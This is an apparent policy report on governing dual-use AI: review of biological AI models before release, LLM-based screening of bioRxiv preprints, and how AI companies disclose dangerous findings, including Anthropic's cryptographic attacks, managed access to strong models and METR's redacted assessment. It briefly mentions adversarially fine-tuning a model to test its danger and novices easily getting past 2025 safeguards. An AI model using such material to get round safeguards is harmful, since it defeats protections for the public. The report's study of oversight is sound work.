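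Funders can change a project most easily because they see it before anyone has trained a model. They can refuse funding, pay for safety tests or require the team to leave certain data out of training. American federal agencies have been given little instruction to do any of this for models. NIH announced independent assessments of risky projects in its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). But the policy separates those projects from purely computational work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A team that only trains and posts a model is therefore mostly exempt.

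Some other funders have agreed to review projects for biosafety and biosecurity anyway, before funding them. They belong to the Bio Funders Compact, which NTI launched in 2024 with CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and the philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio as founding signatories. Governments, foundations and venture capitalists can join. Jaime Yassif of NTI told the National Academies workshop that such reviews can identify risks before research begins, especially outside the United States. She added that the founders were giving more and more attention to computational models. However, Hanke and colleagues report that NTI's recent guidance on these reviews did not yet apply to computational work. A signatory that receives a proposal for a model therefore has to work out its own questions, and a team that dislikes them can apply to a funder outside the compact.

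The researchers' institution can make the next check. American universities have biosafety committees, but these mainly know about physical hazards. A draft NIH policy of August 2026 would strengthen the committees, and Hanke and colleagues want them trained to assess computational research too. The US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has begun extending its dual-use reviews to computation. Jim Brase, its representative at the workshop, said the laboratory still lacked the tools and policies to make release decisions in a "systematic and consistent" way.

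EvolutionaryScale, the developer of ESM3, wrote its own review procedure. The company first tests a new model on a fixed set of tasks related to risk. Outside experts then judge whether the model makes harm more likely or easier to cause, and whether the benefits of releasing it outweigh that risk. If they see a problem, the company chooses from measures it defined in advance, such as restricted access or a staged release. The procedure is sensible, but the company that wants to release the model also runs the review. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy that builds and funds biological models, wrote a risk framework with help from outside experts. Its representative, Girish Patangay, told the National Academies meeting that good advice had been hard to find.

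Once the model works, the developer can upload it to a code host such as GitHub without asking anyone. Some workshop participants thought code repositories were especially risky because users can copy a project and build their own version within minutes. Others replied that much of the code there is messy and hard to run, and worried more about software packaged to run immediately. Deleting a project from the host doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

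Data repositories could check more than they do. Staff at Dryad, which stores research data from all fields, check every submission, mainly for private or sensitive information. If they decline a dataset, they refer the researchers to a repository with controlled access. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad said no other general-purpose repository reviews what it publishes.

Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said that bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine, screen submissions for danger and examine them more closely as the apparent risk rises. But he added, "We need a process for knowing what is something we should worry about". Sharma, Singh and colleagues write in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026) that neither bioRxiv nor the journals have meaningfully updated their dual-use policies since the rise of generative AI. Those policies were built around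 dangerous organisms, so a screener can easily pass a paper that describes an AI model but mentions no such organism.

Journals are usually the last check before publication. After the H5N1 dispute, the American Society for Microbiology created a committee with varied expertise to discuss manuscripts that raise dual-use concerns. It has asked authors for changes but, as of April 2025, had never rejected a paper on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. Between 2017 and 2019, other journals tried a reporting checklist with a free-text box for authors to disclose any dual-use oversight. Sharma and colleagues criticise the checklist because it had no question about how the risk had been assessed. Editors can still have misleading or needlessly detailed passages removed, and *Science* showed with the Microsoft study that a journal can accept tiered access to data. But if a model's weights are already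 public, an editor can do little more than improve the paper's description of it.

### The case for starting earlier

The National Academies workshop brought together 250 people from government, industry, universities, charities and scientific publishing on 3 and 4 April 2025, in person and online. The US National Science Foundation, which sponsored it, wanted to know how scientists could share computational biology responsibly. Many participants answered that the best opportunities to ensure this come before anyone is ready to share.

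Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan microbiologist who was on the US biosecurity board during the H5N1 dispute, said that "the publication stage is way too late in the process" and that most people who review papers at that stage don't know what the concerns are.

AI has made the problem worse by changing when researchers release their work. Anthony Gitter explained that under the traditional system, a model typically appeared with the final paper. Now developers may release the weights before submission, with the preprint or at any later point, and some never write a paper.

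A weakness of early review that got less attention is that nobody knows before training exactly what a model will be able to do, and a broad model may have abilities its developers never planned. A check just before release can use real test results. It makes sense to do both, using the early review to decide which models need the later check.

Participants favoured tiered review to spare harmless work unnecessary paperwork. Alex John London, the workshop's co-chair, described computational biology as a spectrum in which most projects raise little concern and a small portion clearly count as dual-use research of concern. Every developer would answer a few simple questions, such as whether the model could help make a pathogen more harmful. Most would answer no and continue their work. Those who answered yes would undergo closer review, and only the most serious cases would face strong restrictions.

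Some participants also suggested reversing the usual order of access by releasing a model to a few users first, then to more as people learned about its risks. Sever recommended the motto "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which researchers already apply to patient data. Brase doubted that gradual release suits a biological design system, which a person either has or doesn't have. "Once anybody gets access to it, it’s out of your control", he said. That is true of downloaded weights, but not of a model that people use through an API.

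Participants disagreed about who should do the reviewing. Many wanted researchers to take more responsibility, but Gibson thought it would be a mistake to put them in charge of building or running a tiered system. Brase expected government funders to lack the expertise and to ask research institutions for guidance. Patangay, who works for a funder, thought the researchers building a model could judge it better than funders could. Imperiale agreed that researchers know their work best but said they tend to be optimistic about it and unaware of the risks. He hadn't heard of the Biological Weapons Convention until he joined the biosecurity board.

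These positions can be combined. Researchers can describe what they plan to build, since only they know, and someone with less at stake can use that description to decide what should happen next. The workshop did not try to settle on such a scheme, but several participants wanted an authoritative working group to write one, starting with the highest risks.

### A review for a model that doesn't exist yet

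In June 2026, Hanke and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the most detailed public outline of such a review. They argue that biological models suit early review better than chatbots do, because many have a single purpose that the developers know from the start. Some safeguards, such as leaving data out of training, are also possible only early on.

The review has five parts: a trigger, a review of risks, a review of benefits, a combined judgement, and conditions in proportion to the risk. To see how they fit together, suppose a university team wants to build a model that identifies the virus in a sick tomato plant from genetic sequences that growers submit. The team will train the model on sequences it collects from greenhouses, and plans to let anyone download the model.

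A model needs a review if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that its developers can reasonably expect it to have a "capability of concern", which mostly means an ability that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Identifying a tomato virus is not such a capability. The second is that the training data fall into any of the top four Biosecurity Data Levels. The tomato project meets this condition because sequences from plant viruses belong to BDL-1, the lowest of the four. Its lead scientist reports this to the university's review board. If the team had used photographs of spotted leaves instead, it could have started without a review.

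The reviewers then consider the risks. They ask how many worrying abilities the model is likely to have, how severe these are, how many pathogens they would apply to, and whether someone could add more by training the model further. They also look at the data, whether the model would outdo what is already available, and how openly the team wants to release it. The tomato model has no worrying abilities and uses data from the mildest restricted level. Two facts count slightly against it. Nobody else has the greenhouse data, so others couldn't easily build the same thing, and an open release would let people modify the model unobserved. The reviewers would still rate the risk very low.

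To assess the benefits, the reviewers ask who would gain, how soon, how much the model improves on existing methods, and whether a less risky approach would work as well. This part of the framework fits the example poorly. Hanke and colleagues take their benefit factors, such as better vaccines and diagnostics, from work on dangerous pathogens, and say developers should demonstrate a clear public-health application in the near term. A tool that saves a tomato crop has no such application, and neither does much basic research. Without a broader list of benefits, reviewers would undervalue a great deal of useful science.

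Next they combine the two assessments into a composite score and explain in writing anything they can't express as a number. Hanke and colleagues offer no formula or threshold, and say that both need more research. This hardly matters for the tomato model, because there is almost no risk to weigh against even a modest benefit. But if a model had large benefits and large risks, two boards could follow the same instructions and reach opposite decisions.

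Finally, the reviewers recommend conditions. The team may be asked to leave out data, vet users, withhold the weights or not build the model at all, which Hanke and colleagues call a last resort. The tomato team could release its model openly with one "if-then" commitment, promising that if it later wanted the model to predict how viruses behave, it would first return for another review.

Hanke and colleagues want these reviews to be voluntary at first and, if the reviews prove useful, compulsory for models with pandemic-level risks. They hoped the replacement for the 2024 US policy might help, but it came out the following month and dropped even the voluntary review of models. In the United States, such reviews now depend on universities, companies and funders choosing to try them.

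### What developers do at present

The largest survey of current practice is in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The group searched academic databases for papers introducing biological models since September 2024 and found about 34,000 candidates. It used language models to discard irrelevant papers and extract details from the rest, such as training data and safeguards. The final database has 1,196 models. Researchers reviewed 72 prominent models by hand and also checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

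Only 3.2% of the models had a documented safeguard, and over half of those were general-purpose language models such as chatbots. Excluding those language models lowers the figure to 1.4%, which is why Hanke and colleagues state that fewer than 1.5% of biological models have any safeguard. The percentages imply that about 17 models had safeguards. Roughly 11 of these used post-training safety techniques, six had filtered their training data, and only one filtered requests or results during use.

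Checks before release were similarly rare. About 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment, and 2.3% had reported tests for dangerous abilities. Most of these were again language models. About a dozen biological models had an assessment, and nine had reported tests.

These numbers are good evidence that few developers write about safety, but weaker evidence about the danger. Most of the models probably need no safeguard. Nearly half design proteins or small molecules, and many of those have no obvious connection to pathogens. The share of high-risk models with safeguards would be more useful, but Epoch AI doesn't give it. The manual checks would also catch safeguards that the software had wrongly reported more reliably than ones it had missed, and developers may have taken precautions without mentioning them in their papers. On the other hand, Epoch AI did not test whether any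 safeguard worked.

By the same count, 23% of models had open weights, although the *International AI Safety Report* describes most biological tools as open-weight. The samples differ, and Epoch AI's software counted weights as open only if the paper explicitly said so, so its figure is probably too low.

Epoch AI removed the information about safeguards from the public database and shares it on request with people who have a legitimate interest. This is a reasonable precaution because a list of unprotected models would be an attention hazard. Sentinel Bio, the Bio Funders Compact signatory, paid for the survey and has an interest in showing that safeguards are rare, but others can check much of the work using the public data.

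The low numbers contrast with what protein scientists have promised. In 2024 a group of them published voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in their field, and nearly 200 have signed, according to Hanke and colleagues. Pannu and colleagues, two of whom signed, explain that signatories agreed to evaluate AI systems for meaningful safety and security concerns before releasing them, and to help develop ways of doing so. The survey can't show whether they have done this, because it doesn't identify signatories and many of them may not have released a model that needed testing. Part of the difficulty is that no standard test exists for most biological models. The promise would be easier to check if every signatory who released a model added a sentence to the paper saying what they had evaluated, even if they had evaluated nothing.

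### Screening preprints by machine

Sharma and colleagues tried to find out how much worrying material is on bioRxiv, and whether software could spot it. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and used only the titles and abstracts. A search for the names of dangerous agents and for certain technical and policy terms reduced these to 2,361. They took the 1,000 most recent and had a language model, GPT-4.1, score each from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria came from definitions of dual-use research of concern and three dealt with pandemic pathogens. The researchers devised the other five to measure how much sensitive technical detail a text revealed.

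The model scored each of the 1,000 preprints three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The 232 preprints that averaged at least 3 on any criterion were flagged.

The language model flagged 23% of the preprints it read as worrying, but it read fewer than 2% of the bioRxiv collection, all of them already picked out by the keyword search. If it had flagged the rest of the 2,361 search results at the same rate, the total would be about 550, or 1% of the collection. That is about five preprints a week over two years, which human screeners could probably manage.

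Whether they would be the right five is much less certain. Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier in several ways:

- They gave it 500 random bioRxiv preprints that the keyword search had passed over and 500 papers from a server that mostly covers other sciences. The average scores were 0.02 and 0.001, against 1.16 for the selected preprints.
- They measured how well the three runs agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By convention, 0.8 is reliable and 0.67 is enough for tentative conclusions. Eight of the 17 criteria reached the lower mark and none reached the higher one.
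- They repeated the scoring with a second language model. Its average for the selected preprints was 0.19, about a sixth of the first model's.

The random papers were an easy test. They show that the classifier doesn't flag papers indiscriminately, but the keyword search had already separated papers on dangerous viruses from papers on other subjects. A preprint server needs to distinguish a worrying paper about a virus from an ordinary vaccine study of the same virus, and these controls don't test that. One criterion is whether the pathogen could spread widely among people, so a harmless study could be flagged for its subject alone. The gap between the two language models is also concerning because it suggests that the number of flags depends heavily on which model a server uses.

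Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet compared the classifier with human experts on a large scale, and they plan to do so. They also give several criteria different names in different parts of the paper, which makes it hard to tell which ones the classifier scored consistently. They don't claim that the flagged preprints are dangerous or that their authors did anything wrong. For now, the classifier is a prototype for deciding which preprints a human should read first.

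Keyword screening would also miss many biological AI models. The keywords are mostly names of pathogens, toxins and chemical agents, so a paper about a powerful protein-design model could pass without matching any of them. One of the study's simpler proposals looks more promising for models. Preprint servers could ask authors to tick a box if their work raises dual-use concerns. They could also ask what a model was trained on and whether its weights are public. Authors could lie, but the form would at least bring dual-use concerns to the attention of those who had never considered them.

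### Objections to early review

Critics of dual-use reviews have long complained that phrases such as "reasonably anticipated" mean different things to different experts. James Diggans saw the same problem among reviewers of the Microsoft study, who disagreed according to their own tolerance for risk. In the bioRxiv study, even a single language model with fixed written instructions often gave inconsistent judgments. Hanke and colleagues propose giving reviewers training and worked examples, having at least two of them judge each case independently, and keeping an anonymous register of past decisions. The register is the best of these ideas because it would let newcomers see how boards had treated similar models and let researchers measure how often reviewers disagree.

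Small groups might struggle with the extra work. Universities produce the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's database, and an academic team rarely has a biosecurity specialist. Hanke and colleagues reply that few models would need a review, and that a free online questionnaire could give developers a quick first answer. They also think reviewers could reuse much of one model's benefit assessment for similar models.

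The claim that few models would need a review depends on how people interpret the data trigger. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. If its contents counted, nearly 4% of these models would need a review for that reason alone. Far more models use general protein databases, which also contain some viral proteins. Since Hanke and colleagues would require a review for *any* data above the lowest level, a strict board could end up reviewing a large share of ordinary protein models. Setting a minimum amount of such data would prevent this, and would also exempt the tomato team if its collection were small.

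Even a modest number of reviews needs people who understand AI, biology and security, and Hanke and colleagues admit that such people are very scarce. They also warn that giving the work to existing university boards without adding staff could worsen all of the boards' reviews. A panel shared by many universities, perhaps funded by the members of the Bio Funders Compact, seems more realistic than one on every campus.

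Researchers may also have good reason not to report a model. Under the framework, academic team leaders report their own models, knowing that this could delay their work and lose them future funding. Companies have a similar conflict when a review would delay a product. Funders have a second chance to catch a model when they read the grant proposal. They could also check a random sample of the projects whose leaders reported nothing, as the new US policy allows for laboratory research.

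Early review can't reach developers who have no grant or employer to ask for it, such as a hobbyist who trains a model at home and posts it under a false name. Nobody knows how many such models there are, since Epoch AI built its database from papers and would have missed a model released without one. The law doesn't fill this gap either. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, excludes models used only for scientific research, according to Pannu and colleagues. Strict rules in one country could also push developers to another, and Sharma and colleagues count fewer than 25 countries with a formal system for overseeing dual-use research.

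Supporters of early review can partly answer this objection, because people working alone seldom start from nothing. About one in five models in the survey is adapted from an existing one, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. If the teams that make such widely used models decide carefully what to train them on and how to release them, they also limit what a hobbyist can easily do with them. That protection weakens as training gets cheaper and as more capable models become impossible to recall, so reviewers have reason to begin with the large, well-funded projects they can still influence.

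## How AI researchers and companies decide what to disclose

Companies run most of the largest AI projects and mostly decide for themselves what to publish about them. Their current practices go back to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that its language model GPT-2 could continue almost any piece of writing for several paragraphs. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, with about 120 million weights. It held back the three larger versions, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, along with the training data and code. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse.

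OpenAI released the other versions in May, August and November. Between releases, its staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, and researchers at several universities studied the models. In its November report, the company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". A team at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In a Cornell survey, people rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest model's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. That comparison was the most useful product of the staged release, because it gave OpenAI a reason based on data to release the largest model. The forum monitoring provided weaker evidence, since a competent propagandist has no reason to discuss the work in public.

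Critics called OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed journalists before the announcement, and many of them wrote about an AI too dangerous to release, while other scientists had no way to test the claim. Anima Anandkumar, then at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing others from reproducing the work. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University released their own full-size copy, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The restriction had delayed a determined imitator by about six months. OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment, and it was reasonable to rehearse on a fairly harmless model. But the alarm somewhat reduced the credibility the company would need when warning about a more dangerous one.

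In 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 but kept the weights private and sold access through an API. It said it did this because the revenue would pay for research, few people could run such a large model, and the company could respond to misuse more easily. The decision served both safety and business, which has made it hard for outsiders to judge later decisions of this kind.

OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model until August 2025. Before that release, its researchers trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "high" risk threshold. This was a much better check than watching forums, because it tested what a hostile user could do after downloading the model.

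### Impact statements and the Partnership on AI

Academic AI researchers tried to make thinking about harm a routine part of their conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible bad consequences, though authors could write that the requirement didn't apply to them. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a sample of these statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) and found that some were specific and others vague.

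After one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a question about negative impacts in a longer checklist. By 2024 the checklist also included a question about what safeguards authors had adopted for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "no" or "not applicable". The safeguards question is better than the old statement because it concerns something the authors have done, which a reviewer can look for in the paper.

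In May 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It addressed two to each of three groups:

- Researchers should disclose more in their papers, including possible harms, and make it normal to discuss the consequences of research.
- Research leaders should review likely consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify bad ones.
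- Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

The advice to conferences has been the most visibly adopted. NeurIPS reviewers can refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers, although that practice began before the recommendations and can't be attributed entirely to the Partnership. The effect of the advice to commend researchers is much harder to trace. The Partnership had no power to enforce any of its recommendations. In 2023 it published separate guidance for companies that deploy large models. By then the most capable systems were reaching the public as products, often with a company report that no conference had reviewed.

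### Reporting tests for chemical and biological misuse

Those company reports, usually called model reports or system cards, are now the main place where developers disclose tests for chemical and biological misuse. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) say in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers often leave out basic information about how they ran the tests. STREAM is a reporting standard they wrote after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method.

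Suppose a company reports that its model scored 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That number means very little alone. Under STREAM, the company would explain what kind of misuse the test relates to and what score would have indicated a worrying ability or ruled one out. It would give the number of questions, the grading method, the exact version of the model and the uncertainty in the result, along with how well human experts did and how their test differed from the model's. It would also state whether the model's safeguards were active, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is.

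The report should then explain what the company concluded, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, how long the company had to interpret the results before launch, and whether anyone notably disagreed. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could get a good mark for perfectly describing a poor test.

Hardly any of this information would help someone make a weapon, but a few items could, such as a sample question with its answer or the techniques that got the best performance out of the model. For those, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave out the sensitive details, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement in the report. Safety is therefore a weak reason for a company to leave out the number of questions or the grading method.

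The 2026 study of novices who solved biology problems with language models is a good example of what researchers can publish safely. Zhang and colleagues justified the work by noting that earlier tests mostly measured a model's answers to single questions, which could underestimate or overestimate how much it helps a person who works with it for hours. Policymakers needed a better measurement. The researchers could name their eight tests, describe the formats and report each group's results without printing a usable laboratory procedure.

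They also disclosed that the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, which weakens the comparison between the two groups. Readers need to know this, and it doesn't help an attacker.

Some of the tests in the study were proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect all the questions. Besides hazard, another reason to keep test questions private is that once the answers are public, a high score may only show that a person or a model has seen them before. A few participants found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early.

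### A ladder of disclosure

Companies and researchers have no common way of describing how much they have withheld. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed one in July with a "disclosure ladder" of four levels:

- L0, public: the code, the evaluation method, the overall results, a summary of the uncertainties and any data that the law allows.
- L1, public with redactions: the same material without sensitive prompts, weights or details of attacks, and with a logged reason for each decision.
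- L2, controlled access: sensitive material goes to vetted outsiders who want to repeat the work or look for flaws in it.
- L3, delayed release: the researchers announce now that the material exists and why they are holding it back, then release it when the risk has fallen or a remedy exists.

The ladder has no level for saying nothing or for withholding something permanently. The list of toxic molecules in the drug-discovery case wouldn't fit any level, because its owners never intend to release it.

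The procedure for choosing a level is more original than the levels themselves. A committee would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. For each proposed restriction, it would record who could misuse the material and how, the likelihood and size of the harm, what could reduce the risk, which level applies, and when to reconsider. If any of these is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would name the members and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee with at least half new members would then review it.

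Navaie's proposal would give companies a loophole by letting their own safety teams stand in for the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary, although claims that a method makes AI safer would still need a named external reviewer. The ladder also covers trade secrets as well as hazardous information, while the committee's form covers only misuse. A company with a purely commercial reason would therefore have nothing to write under "who could misuse this". That may be an oversight, but it would be useful if it made companies admit when their reason was commercial.

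Nobody has yet shown that such committees would reach consistent decisions. Navaie tested a scheme for scoring research papers, which is a different task, and found good agreement between raters on eight papers (0.79, where 1 is perfect). In a separate pilot, he found that none of ten AI alignment papers cited an independent check of its main claim. He coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the upper confidence limit on the share citing such a check is about 28%. Still, if outside checks are anywhere near that rare when authors are free to share everything, giving checkers access to material won't be enough unless somebody pays them.

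### Two decisions in cryptography

In 2026 Anthropic twice had to decide how to disclose weaknesses that its models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. It published nearly everything in the first case and very little in the second.

The first case concerned HAWK, a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the number of steps expected to break the smallest version of HAWK from about 2^64 to 2^38, which is 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remained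 impractical to break but were much weaker than their designers had thought.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June. It consulted academics and sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners. In July it notified the standard's public mailing list and released a full technical paper with demonstration code. It also published an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, along with a record of the model's reasoning.

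The decision to publish was easy because nobody was using HAWK. The standards contest is meant to find flaws before anyone relies on a scheme. PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Publication also let others check the result. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that an attack that runs in a few hours is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. The AES result took two Anthropic researchers nearly a month to confirm. The company held back details of several other attacks on weakened ciphers until it had studied them further, which is ordinary scientific caution.

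Green also thought this was a good time to learn which of the new public-key schemes are sound, because the world is already replacing its older ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic ended its July post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use, and said it hoped universities, governments and industry would help to answer.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

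| | HAWK, July 2026 | Cryptography in use, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who learned of it early | HAWK's designers, academics, the US government and industry partners | The US government |
| What the public got | A full paper and working code | The existence of weaknesses, and advice to change systems |
| What the companies withheld | Details of some other, less developed attacks | Algorithm names, methods and discovery dates |
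| Who can check the finding | Anyone who can run the code | People with confidential access |

The difference is mostly justified. A full paper in December could have exposed systems that people depend on every day. The usual software practice of waiting for a patch doesn't fit either, because the weakness is in the mathematics and the algorithm has to be replaced. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, an effective fix exists but spreads slowly. US post-quantum standards already include replacements, but moving everyone to them takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

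Withholding the names also does limited harm to defenders, because the official advice is the same whichever algorithm is affected. It mainly harms organisations that can't replace everything quickly and would like to know what to replace first.

The methods may not stay secret for long, however. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could well do the same, and it would know from the announcement that the search is worthwhile. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, withholding the methods only allows more time for the replacement. Under Navaie's scheme, a delayed release would come with a date or condition for reconsidering the delay. The joint statement has neither, though the companies could have promised a review every six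 months without revealing anything sensitive.

The public part of the disclosure went badly at first. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages. On Monday, Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on the new quantum-era standards, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the US National Security Agency urged everyone to move quickly to quantum-era cryptography, citing private disclosures from AI companies. That same day, it joined other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

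The joint statement on Saturday, partly an attempt to correct this, explained that the new weaknesses were unrelated to Monday's papers and did not affect the new standards. Publishing that explanation on Wednesday would have been just as safe. A team that plans to withhold the details of a result should agree beforehand on what it will say about the severity, because otherwise people will guess.

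### Access to the strongest models

The companies must also decide who may use the models that produce such findings. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to its announcement, both use the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

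OpenAI made a similar choice in September. It said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would have access to the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

This is managed access applied to a general-purpose product. Unlike refusing everyone, it lets a hospital's security team use the stronger model to look for flaws in its own systems, while withholding that model from a stranger with a new account. It also lets a company launch a product months before it would be comfortable giving everyone the full version. But the safeguards on the public version have to work, and most of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had little trouble with those of 2025.

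The vetting gives Anthropic a lot of power over research. A scientist who wants to test the company's claims about Mythos has to apply to it for access, and so does a security firm that competes with one of its partners. If Anthropic gave reasons for refusals, as IBBIS does, favouritism would be easier to spot.

### METR's redacted assessment

A company can also withhold evidence about its own research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers could use internal systems much as employees do. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment,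 although Anthropic let them use its models for free.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't easily judge that estimate, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

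The agreement did protect readers in one respect, by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than removing information without telling readers, and it allows comparisons over time. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted, but by November it could no longer say that about Anthropic.

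METR has also disagreed with a company that gives it access. In May it wrote that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, objecting to the small sample and framing of a staff survey, among other things (METR, 2026). In November it reviewed the company's August report after reading a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

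### Safety reasons and commercial secrecy

Companies have a motive to present trade secrecy as a safety measure. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no information about the model's size, training data or methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. He was unusually frank, and without his answer outsiders could not have known how much each reason mattered.

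Anthropic's explanation for the METR redactions is harder to classify. Information that speeds up other developers is commercially valuable, and it could also be dangerous if AI is advancing too fast for people to control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on companies to "pace the frontier", so the company may sincerely hold both reasons. But it profits from the redactions either way, which is a good argument for letting someone outside the company review them.

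A simple test of a disclosure decision is whether the stated reason covers everything the company withheld. It largely does for the cryptography in use, since methods and algorithm names would help an attacker. It covers less of what was withheld from the August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...", while its central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

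Disclosing that uncertainty seems unlikely to have helped a rival build anything, so neither safety nor commercial secrecy is a good explanation for leaving it out of the public version. The difference between the two versions is small, and Anthropic evidently let METR describe it in public. But the public version made the company look further from its threshold than the private one did, and readers learned this only because an outsider had seen both.

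Another test is whether the company will show the material in confidence to someone who can't exploit it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked Anthropic in November for the full METR report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), she calls the information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeats that it could accelerate other developers. She accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, a trade-off she says the company continues to assess.

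In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial material but said that this did not rule out showing it to a committee. He is right, because a committee of MPs doesn't train AI models, and the report could help a competitor only if it leaked. Leaks do happen, so Anthropic could reasonably ask for a reading room, numbered copies or a briefing by METR. If it refused even those, that would suggest its concern was wider than the one it had given.

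### Who can check a decision to withhold

An outsider's ability to check such a decision depends mainly on what the company has withheld. Anyone with the skill can check a published attack such as the one on HAWK. Governments are in the best position to check the December weaknesses. The Record reported that month, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, that the US had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency has its own cryptographers, so its confirmation is real corroboration. But the public has to trust the agencies as well as the companies, and the agencies may have their own reasons for wanting a weakness kept quiet.

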